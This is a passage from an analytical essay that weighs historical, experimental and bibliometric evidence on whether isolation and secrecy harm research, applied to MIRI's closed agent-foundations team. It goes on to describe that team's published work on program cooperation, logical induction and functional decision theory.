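Iaria and colleagues tested whether the separation did harm by comparing fields that had depended on the other camp's research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations of frontier research (papers that ended up among the most cited in their field) were to work from the other camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The estimates, based on 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914, imply that American biochemists' output fell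 after 1914 by about 0.15 papers a year relative to biologists', or about a third. For Italian physicists, who relied on the other camp even more, the estimated fall was 55 percent relative to a field that used only home research.

Access to the very best work mattered most. The effect was at least twice as large for reliance on the top 1 percent of papers as for reliance on the top 3 percent. Output also fell by more papers among scientists with above-average records than among the rest, although they had published more to begin with. This is some evidence against the idea that exceptional people can do without the outside world.

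The separated scientists published less, and they do not seem to have compensated by being more original. They introduced fewer new technical words, which Iaria and colleagues used as a sign of new concepts ("isotope" and "superconductor" date from this period). However, scientists who publish less will usually introduce fewer new words even if each paper is as original as before. For those who had relied heavily on enemy research, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell by about its entire prewar level, but only 234 people in the sample had such a paper.

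The main threat to these conclusions is the war, which took students and attention away from all kinds of research. Iaria and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing scientists in the same field, camp and year, and by repeating the analysis without chemists. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign work had not died at unusual rates. The result held up, but two doubts remain. Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less. Their decline was about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on the other camp, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.136 on the main measure). The scientists who had relied on the other camp had also still not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended, so either lost contact does lasting damage or something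 else was holding them back.

This method would also miss any benefit that isolation brought to a whole field. Its strictest version is designed to exclude breakthroughs that raised the output of a whole field in one camp, such as the first version of quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg worked out in Göttingen in 1925 while the boycott was still in force. His work shows that a community can make deep conceptual progress while half the scientific world is boycotting it. But Heisenberg had excellent colleagues at home, where scientists had won more than 40 percent of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and he had also worked with Niels Bohr in neutral Copenhagen.

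### Soviet and American mathematics

Mathematics is closer to agent foundations than biochemistry is, because it needs little equipment and advances mostly through new concepts and proofs. From 1922 to 1992 the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, with varying severity. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. Officials read the letters they sent abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish outside the country.

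Borjas and Doran show in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that mathematics developed differently in the Soviet Union and the United States. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Much of the difference goes back to a few founders. Andrey Kolmogorov established a school at Moscow State University that attracted some of the best young mathematicians for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved one of Hilbert's famous problems and started the field of symplectic topology. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott had a similar influence on the topology of manifolds, and nobody in the Soviet Union matched the body of work that followed. The differences also had causes other than isolation. Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers,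 and statistics was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data.

Around 1990, when Soviet mathematicians began to visit and emigrate in large numbers, Americans found that the Soviets had already worked on some of their open problems. Borjas and Doran quote a newspaper interview with the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, could help because Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis called it "a whole new world I had access to". His account is consistent with evidence that people rarely rediscover ordinary results, though we can't tell from one enthusiastic interview how common such cases were.

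Much of this Soviet work was openly published. American organizations had been translating Soviet scientific journals since 1949, but scientists did not always read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt. Soviet rockets had found the belt in 1959, and two translated journals had already reported it. Soviet authors also put some of their best results in books, and few of those books came out in English.

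After 1990 the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even for papers written before 1990, the share rose to 40 percent above its earlier trend. Émigrés at American universities citing their own early work may explain some of this. But many Americans probably began using old results only when they could phone the author or visit a nearby office. If so, a team that releases its papers after years of secrecy cannot count on people using them.

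Borjas and Doran mainly asked how the Soviet arrivals affected American mathematicians' output. They compared Americans whose fields overlapped heavily with Soviet specialties with those whose fields did not. Americans with a large overlap had the most to gain from Soviet ideas, but they published less after 1992. Borjas and Doran estimate that complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output by about 2.2 papers by 2008, in a period when the average American published 6.8. Even counting the émigrés' own papers, total output was not clearly different from what it would have been if they had not come.

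The ideas may still have been valuable. They arrived with 336 unusually productive people who needed jobs and journal space, while the number of university posts barely grew and 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991. This competition could hide a large benefit from the ideas, and a count of papers is a poor measure of how good the theorems were. The émigrés' students did publish more over their careers than other students at the same institutions, which suggests that they learned something valuable, unless the émigrés simply attracted better students.

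Soviet mathematics was strong, but by one mathematician's account it did best when its isolation was loosest. Borjas and Doran quote Boris Polyak, who lived through the period and called 1955 to 1970 both the golden age of Soviet mathematics and the least oppressive time. In the 1940s and early 1950s an official's malice could send a researcher to a labor camp, and after 1970 the restrictions did more and more damage.

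### Secret patents and earlier disclosure

The First World War and the boycott mainly kept scientists from reading other people's work. In the Second World War, many American inventors could read whatever was public but could not publish what they had found. This is closer to MIRI's policy, except that the inventors did not choose it.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued on more than 11,000 applications during World War II. An order halted examination of the application and prohibited the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The orders were especially common in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The office lifted nearly all of them together at the end of the war.

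The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, which supports MIRI's belief that an organization can withhold dangerous knowledge, at least for a few years. But Gross found that secrecy also restricted commercial use and held back later inventions that built on the secret ones. Firms that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected kinds of technology, and Gross could still see the effect in 1960, fifteen years after the war.

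The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate because the patent office concentrated its orders on fields that mattered to the war, and these fields changed in many other ways when peace came and military demand fell. Firms also lost patent rights and sales because of the orders. A nonprofit institute with nothing to sell would not react to that loss, but the delay to later work would still be a concern.

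A later change in patent law made inventions public sooner. Before 2000, the American patent office kept applications private until it granted a patent, which could take years. Since then, it has published most of them 18 months after filing. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change, and found that earlier disclosure led to 5 to 15 percent fewer applications that conflicted with pending ones.

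If such conflicts are a fair measure of duplicated effort, secrecy caused some of the duplication, but most of it had other causes. Full openness might reduce duplication more than this change did, since every application still stayed secret for a year and a half. But the conflicts may also overstate the benefit of openness, since two applications can conflict even if neither inventor repeated the other's work. Either way, the evidence gives some support to Soares's view that wasted rediscovery would be a tolerable drawback of secrecy. The loss of follow-on work that Gross found looks more serious.

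Easier access can also bring in people with different ideas. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to some kinds of genetically engineered mice and imposed terms that many academic scientists found burdensome. Late in the decade, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that made these mice easier for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray and colleagues compared later research building on these mice with research on mice the agreements did not cover. They found that easier access attracted new researchers and led to more varied lines of work, without reducing the creation of new engineered mice.

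The comparison could mislead if scientists were about to take more interest in DuPont's mice anyway. The comparison is also about access to a tool, since anyone could already read the papers describing the mice. But a new concept is also a kind of tool, and its inventors are unlikely to think of all its uses, so a closed team gives up the uses that only outsiders would have found.

### A community of thousands and a team of twenty

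The wartime and Soviet evidence is about whole countries, so how far it applies to a team of twenty is a matter of judgment. Computer models, by contrast, can vary a group's size and its isolation separately.

Borjas and Doran counted 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, or about 190 per field if spread evenly over the 63 fields in their data. A Soviet mathematician with a new proof could show it to experts who had not helped write it, including some who wanted to find mistakes. Several generations of students could extend the work, and professors at other universities had different research tastes. Someone in a team of twenty has only nineteen colleagues, all with the same employer, and most of them probably joined because they already agreed about which questions matter. The success of Soviet mathematics therefore shows that good foundational work can survive political isolation, but not that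 it can survive without independent critics.

A large community can also pursue more ideas at once, so if one school follows a bad idea for a decade, others are still working on different ones. A small team may have only one or two ideas to follow. Even a large community can have lasting gaps, though. An American panel reported in 1961 that the Soviet Union had never contributed anything significant to algebraic geometry, and Soviet mathematicians were still doing little in the field in the 1980s. A team of twenty will lack expertise in most fields and has to get it from outside.

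In this respect a closed team is better off than Soviet mathematicians were. It can avoid the losses that Iaria and colleagues measured, as long as secrecy does not make the team insular.

A community's size also affects how easily outsiders can learn its ideas once its isolation ends. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians moved abroad, and thousands more stayed at home but could now talk freely to foreigners. American mathematicians seem to have needed those conversations to make full use of papers that had been in their libraries for years. A closed team has only a few people who can explain its ideas, and if they have moved on to other work by the time it publishes, readers will have only the papers.

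## Group size and communication in models, experiments and publication data

Wars and boycotts cut researchers off from some of their colleagues, but they also changed much else. In a computer simulation or a laboratory game, an experimenter can control who sees whose results and keep everything else the same. Such work has shown that a group can do better when its members know less about each other's results, but only on certain kinds of problem, and usually only if they eventually share what they have learned.

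### Four researchers and two treatments

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagined four medical researchers who each choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know exactly how well the old treatment works, so they can learn which is better only by trying the new one. Each researcher tries it only if she thinks it is probably better.

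At the start, researchers A, B, C and D give the new treatment a 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 chance of being better, so only C and D try it. It is better, but both get an unlucky result, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. The chance that both are unlucky is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. By Bayes' rule, each unlucky result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. After D learns of both results, her odds fall from 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94 to 1, to about 0.86 to 1, which is a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now think the new treatment is probably not better, so nobody tries it again or gets the evidence that would change their minds.

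Now suppose the four sit in a line, in the order C, A, B, D, and each sees only her own results and those of her immediate neighbors.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After everyone sees both results | After each sees only her own and her neighbors' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D has not heard about C's bad luck, so she tries the new treatment again. Two good results in a row would raise her belief to 0.74 and that of B, who sits next to her, to 0.59. B would then start using the new treatment, A would see B's results, and C might eventually see A's. Even with only her own results, D would have a one-in-three chance of never giving up, whereas she would give up immediately if she knew about C's result.

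Zollman simulated many such groups, using a general version of the model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The researchers start with random beliefs, then repeatedly choose a method, observe results and update their beliefs until they have all abandoned the better method or are all almost certain of it. He compared a circle, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbors, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the circle settled on the better method more often, but the complete network settled faster. He then tried every possible network of three to six people. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest were complete or nearly complete.

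A result that is misleading by chance reaches everyone at once in a complete network but only a few researchers in a sparse one, where somebody is more likely to keep testing the better method. Researchers in a sparse network take longer to agree because good results also spread slowly. Zollman (2009) gives peptic ulcers as a real example of a field that agreed too early. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach tissue, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for their work in 2005.

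The model rests on several strong assumptions. Researchers never try a method they think is worse, whether out of curiosity or for the good of the group. Using the old method yields no new information, and everyone knows the few success rates that the new one might have. Sparse communication improves accuracy only when the new method is better. When the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and well-connected networks do so sooner. Zollman recommends limiting information only "without making the network disconnected", because a researcher with the right answer but no links to others cannot help them.

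### Why the problem has to be hard

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with different parameters. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, and his simulated researchers had to work out whether the new rate was 0.501 or 0.499. A researcher who treats 1,000 patients with the new method can expect either 501 or 499 successes, depending on which rate is true, but chance typically moves the count by about 16. She learns almost nothing from one round, so a misleading run of results is very likely.

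If the two possible success rates are 0.53 and 0.47, the expected counts are 530 and 470, and one round is nearly enough to tell them apart. In a group of six, the circle's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when the new method's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.53. It also shrank when researchers gathered more data in each round or when the group was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The circle was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

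Sparse communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and two theories that are hard to tell apart. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a review of the field, Zollman accepts that the value of diverse approaches depends critically on how hard the problem is.

Agent foundations looks like a hard problem in this sense, since few people work on it and they get little evidence about which ideas are right. But Rosenstock and colleagues give two reasons for not taking the model as advice, even for hard problems. Researchers usually can't know beforehand how hard their problem is, because that depends on how much better one theory is than the other, which is what they are trying to find out. And when data are scarce, the members of a group need to see all of it. Adding researchers or collecting more data made the simulated groups just as accurate without the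 long delay. If neither is possible, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that some researchers test the method they currently think is worse.

Other versions of the model support this last suggestion. Rosenstock and colleagues describe one by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers occasionally try the option they think is worse. When they do so often enough, complete networks outperform circles. Complete networks also do better in a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members try to mislead the rest. MIRI's researchers were already doing some of this exploration by working on questions that few others pursued, and they would have done it whether or not they published.

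### Copying the best solution so far

A second family of models covers research with thousands of possible approaches, which a choice between two treatments models poorly. Each approach is a point on a landscape, and its height represents its quality. On a smooth landscape with one peak, anyone who keeps making small improvements will reach the top. In a complex problem, the value of each choice depends on the others, so the landscape has many peaks, and someone who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low one.

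*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) reports a simulation of agents searching landscapes of this kind. Less successful agents copied more successful ones, and Lazer and Friedman varied how quickly information traveled between them. On complex problems, groups with fast communication did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the best early solution and stopped looking elsewhere. Slower groups searched more of the landscape before they agreed.

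People do not always behave like this. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people, who searched a map for the most rewarding position and saw the results of their neighbors in one of eight networks. They chose maps that should have favored slow communication, but the groups with fast communication did better. Groups that shared results also did better on average than people searching independently. Zollman's review lists this experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, which makes the laboratory evidence look more uniform than it is.

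One reason for the disagreement is that people learn from each other in different ways. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated ten networks and could reproduce either result by changing how members learned. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, and sparse groups did better when members copied the most successful member. Following the majority slows people down because they don't all immediately adopt one person's lucky find.

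Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the effect of communication speed on work closer to research. They recruited 180 people for 16 data-science competitions, in which teams with fast and slow communication worked on the same statistical modeling problems. The teams with slow communication found the better solution every time. Participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own, the kind of copying that makes fast communication risky in Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

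Besides copying each other, researchers who work together can repair each other's ideas and arrive at something none of them would have found alone. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds this kind of collaboration to the landscape model. Agents that mostly copied often did worse than if they had worked independently, and they did better in sparse networks than in dense ones. Dense networks gave better results when the agents mostly collaborated.

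Deconfusion seems closer to collaboration, because nobody can copy a concept that its inventor cannot yet state clearly. If so, the result favors close contact among people working on the same confusion, which MIRI's closed retreats gave their attendees. It also means that excluding someone who could have contributed would hurt the work.

### Combining two lines of work

The strongest experimental support for separating people comes from a game in which players had to combine two sets of discoveries. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) divided 144 students recruited in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to make a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients, and was paid more for a higher total score.

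The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, two of which produced a new ingredient. One, A1, led to A2 and then A3, and the other, B1, led to B2 and B3. A player had to combine A3 with B3 to go further.

In twelve groups, all six players saw each other's remedies after every turn. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, one player at a time joined another pair for three turns and then returned to their partner. Each pair received two visitors and sent out two.

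Half of the fully connected groups discovered A3 and a third discovered B3, but none discovered both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups discovered both, and all seven combined them. Once somebody in a fully connected group had made progress on one path, the others earned more by following it than by starting the other. These groups made their best remedies after about 35 turns on average and never explored the other path. The pairs copied just as readily, but they had fewer people to copy, so different pairs often took different paths.

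Five partly connected groups failed despite the separation. In three of them, all the pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, pairs started on different paths, but after the visits the less successful pairs abandoned theirs before either path was complete.

Derex and Boyd attribute the contrast with Mason and Watts to the task. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could move to any position at any time, so a group on a low peak could escape with one lucky jump. In the remedy game, a group committed to path A could not reach the valuable end of path B without first going back through worse remedies. Foundational research probably has some of this structure, since Soares thought that researchers could reach some ideas only after others had matured. But Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required two separate lines of work. Their result shows that separation can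 help in such cases, but not how common these cases are in science.

Players could also learn another player's discovery by looking at a screen. Learning is harder in real life, and small groups can lose skills, so Derex and Boyd expect the best arrangement to lie between isolation and full contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, later found in a simulation that an intermediate degree of separation led to the most cultural accumulation. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, report a related pattern within teams. Teams whose members interacted less were better at innovating and worse at refining, although the effects were modest.

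### Small teams and disruptive papers

None of these experiments tests whether small teams produce more original work than large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied this question in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, using records of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tend to produce work that draws attention away from what came before it, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. According to The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, the difference appears even between teams of one and teams of ten.

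Wu and colleagues measured this with a disruption index that they adapted from work by the sociologist Jason Owen-Smith. For any paper, they count three kinds of later work: *nᵢ* items that cite the paper but none of its references, *nⱼ* items that cite both, and *nₖ* items that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

*D* = (*nᵢ* − *nⱼ*) / (*nᵢ* + *nⱼ* + *nₖ*).

*D* is 1 if all later works that cite the paper or its references cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. If 10 works cite only the paper, 4 cite both and 6 cite only the references, *D* is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3.

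Critics have found problems with how the index treats references. If the same paper had a longer reference list, and 46 later items instead of 6 cited only those references, its *D* would be 6/60, or 0.1, although its contribution had not changed. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that reference lists have grown over time and that this biases the index downward. After adjusting for this, they found only a very small relationship between disruption and team size. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically scores 1 if anybody cites it, because there are no recorded references for later items to cite. They were criticizing the related claim that science has become less disruptive, but the same flaw can affect comparisons of team size if small teams' papers are more likely to have missing references.

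The index also does not measure whether a paper is right. If members of an insular school all cited their founder's paper and never the outside work it drew on, that paper would get a high score. People also do not end up in small teams by chance. Physics World reports Evans's explanation that small teams cannot compete with large ones at building on earlier work, and so have more to gain from trying something different. If he is right, small teams produce disruptive work partly because of the projects they choose, and larger teams that chose the same projects might do as well.

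Wu and colleagues also define a team as the people named on a paper. *Embedded Agency* has two authors, so it would count as the work of a small team even if MIRI had employed a thousand people. The finding is therefore better evidence for letting two or three people write a paper together than for keeping an institute small.

In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected teams, expecting most of them to fail. If each team independently has a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one of twenty teams succeeds is 64 percent. This supports funding MIRI as one of many different bets more than it supports relying on MIRI on the grounds that nobody else is working on the problem.

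### Applying the results to a closed team

In Zollman's example, D benefits because she does not hear about C's bad luck. MIRI's policy instead limited what outsiders could learn about MIRI's work. Its researchers could still read everything that others published, so they were as exposed to the field's mistakes as anyone. Other researchers were not exposed to MIRI's mistakes, but they also could not learn from its successes. A closed team gets the independence in Zollman's model only if it also pays little attention to outside work, which makes it insular.

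Groups in the simulations and experiments benefited from separation because they later exchanged results. In the first 36 turns of the remedy game, the stage most like a team that never releases anything, the separated pairs were behind the fully connected groups. The pairs overtook them through the visits. A closed team that reads widely can still combine others' discoveries with its own, as a pair could after receiving a visitor. But if it keeps the combination private, nobody else can build on it.

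The game involved little exchange, since each pair saw only four visits of three turns each. A closed team might get much of the same benefit by occasionally exchanging visiting researchers with another alignment group in confidence. MIRI could also have had two or three pairs of its own researchers work on the same question for a few months without contact between pairs. Its 2018 policy instead let researchers share any idea with colleagues immediately, which is better than separating them if they mostly collaborated but worse if they mostly adopted the most promising idea at MIRI.

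Strong convictions make isolation riskier. Zollman (2009) found that either extreme initial beliefs or limited information can keep a group from agreeing too soon, but that with both, the members may never agree, leaving some with the worse method indefinitely. A team that recruits people who already share its view of the problem and then limits their contact with critics comes close to meeting both conditions.

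These models leave out most of what Soares considered important. In them, sharing a result takes no time and expecting to publish doesn't make anyone think less freely, so the models cannot be used to test MIRI's claim that focus and privacy speed up thought. Simulated researchers also receive a score for each attempt, whereas people working on agent foundations mostly have to judge arguments. Zollman's review describes only a few models of researchers judging arguments. In one, by Borg and colleagues, whether communication helps depends on whether researchers are willing to share arguments against their own current position.

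Time pressure weakens the case for sparse communication. Suppose a sparse network has a 90 percent chance of finding the right answer but needs twenty years, while a dense one has an 85 percent chance and needs five. The sparse network is better if both would finish in time, but the dense one is more likely to produce a right answer in time if there is more than about a 6 percent chance of a deadline between the fifth year and the twentieth. MIRI thought a much greater chance of an early deadline was plausible, but it also thought a wrong answer could be catastrophic, which is a reason to care about the sparse network's five-point advantage.

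A group can get some of both advantages by working separately for a while and then comparing results, as long as it compares them early enough. Soares set no date for releasing MIRI's results, so there was no guarantee that MIRI would share them while others could still use them.

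## What the agent-foundations team published and how others used it

MIRI published by default until late 2018 and released some of the agent-foundations team's work afterwards, so anyone can examine what a small team achieved on these questions while it was still mostly open. Four of its results show what deconfusion meant in practice and how much the team drew on other people's work.

### Programs that read each other's code

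In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In one version, each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1 when they could have had $2.

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players in a prisoner's dilemma who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because they will reason alike. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument looks circular, since each player's reason for cooperating is that the other will. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that players can cooperate despite this circularity if they are programs that read each other's source code.

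Game theorists had already studied such programs. J. V. Howard, Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz each described one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two such copies form what Tennenholtz called a "program equilibrium", a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing their own program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

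Barasz and colleagues studied a program they called FairBot, which looks for a proof. If FairBot can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles the question. According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. The argument then goes as follows:

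1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *P* is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so *P* will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

Neither program has to commit first, and the two can be written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the axioms prove only true statements.

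FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the program that always cooperates. To explain why this is reasonable, they imagined someone with a cold who infects her friends to repay the virus for not making her sicker. They also found that no program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that particular program.

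The setting is very artificial. Real agents cannot exchange their source code with perfect reliability, and the search for a proof might take impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues claimed only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

Much of the result came from people outside MIRI's staff. Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission. They developed the project at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and thanked LessWrong readers for comments on a preprint. If Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz worked independently, the copy-matching program is another idea that people discovered more than once. The step from matching code to proving things about it seems to have taken longer, and it came from a small group that talked openly with a larger one.

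### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Most people who have not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would give it about a 10 percent chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow that estimate. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Since a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. By the same argument, anyone who fully obeyed the theory would know every provable fact of mathematics.

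The team's answer was logical induction, which it set out in full in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account. Logical induction treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets prices at which anyone can buy or sell these shares, and a price of 75 cents means the reasoner thinks the statement is 75 percent likely to be true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true.

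A *trader* is a strategy for deciding what to buy and sell each day at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently computable" means roughly that the time needed to compute the trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

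Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for each of a thousand digits too far along to calculate quickly. A trader could sell one share in each statement for a total of $500. When the theorem prover reaches those digits, about a hundred will turn out to be 7s, so the trader will pay out $1 on each of those and keep about $400. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would have no limit. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must eventually price such shares at about 10 cents. The price of any one statement must also settle down over time. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

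Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that they and earlier writers had wanted in a good reasoner about mathematics, such as being well calibrated and expecting one's future beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones. They aimed directly at only two, that the method be computable and that nobody be able to exploit it in practice, and found that the other ten follow. They proved that a computable method satisfying the logical induction criterion exists for any theorem prover. This removes some confusion about what it could mean to reason well about mathematics without already knowing all of it. But the guarantees concern the long run, not how good the method's probabilities are at any particular time. MIRI regarded logical induction as an interesting hint about mathematical reasoning, not a full explanation.

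The problem was well known. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Ian Hacking had both proposed weaker rules of consistency for limited reasoners. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells had also suggested that such a reasoner need only avoid the losing bets that somebody could find in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues call this idea the cornerstone of their framework. They added an exact criterion and a proof that a computer could satisfy it. Both the problem and the rough idea had been in print for decades, which gives some support to the LessWrong reader who thought nobody else had been close to the result.

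### Predictors and lesions

The team's decision theory is better known than its work in logic, and philosophers have criticized it much more. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces the theory through two standard problems.

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that causes the best outcome. Since the choice can't change what is in the opaque box, it recommends taking both. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news, which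 is taking only the opaque box.

The smoking-lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. Under causal decision theory, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because it does her no harm. Under the usual form of evidential decision theory, she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think each theory gets one of the two problems wrong.

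| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take the opaque box | Take the opaque box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

*Functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 into each. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so she in effect carries out the same calculation. The lesion doesn't calculate anything, so its link with smoking is only a correlation and the agent should ignore it.

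Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that others had explored similar ideas, among them the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, the computer scientist Gary Drescher, and Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory* on the open forum LessWrong in 2009. Dai's agent chooses the output of its own program that would be best according to its original beliefs, without updating those beliefs on what it has observed. MIRI included updateless decision theory in its 2018 list of conceptual progress to which it had contributed. Yudkowsky and Soares saw their own contribution as a single simple rule that selects the more rewarding choice in all these problems.

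### What philosophers objected to

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission. The editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz published his report partly to explain why the theory was having trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. He also thinks the theory is wrong.

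In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. Functional decision theory can recommend refusing, because a blackmailer who predicts a refusal usually won't make the threat. Schwarz objects that this victim has already been threatened, so it doesn't help them that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He also cites related theories by academic philosophers, including Edward McClennen's 1990 book on how to stick to plans.

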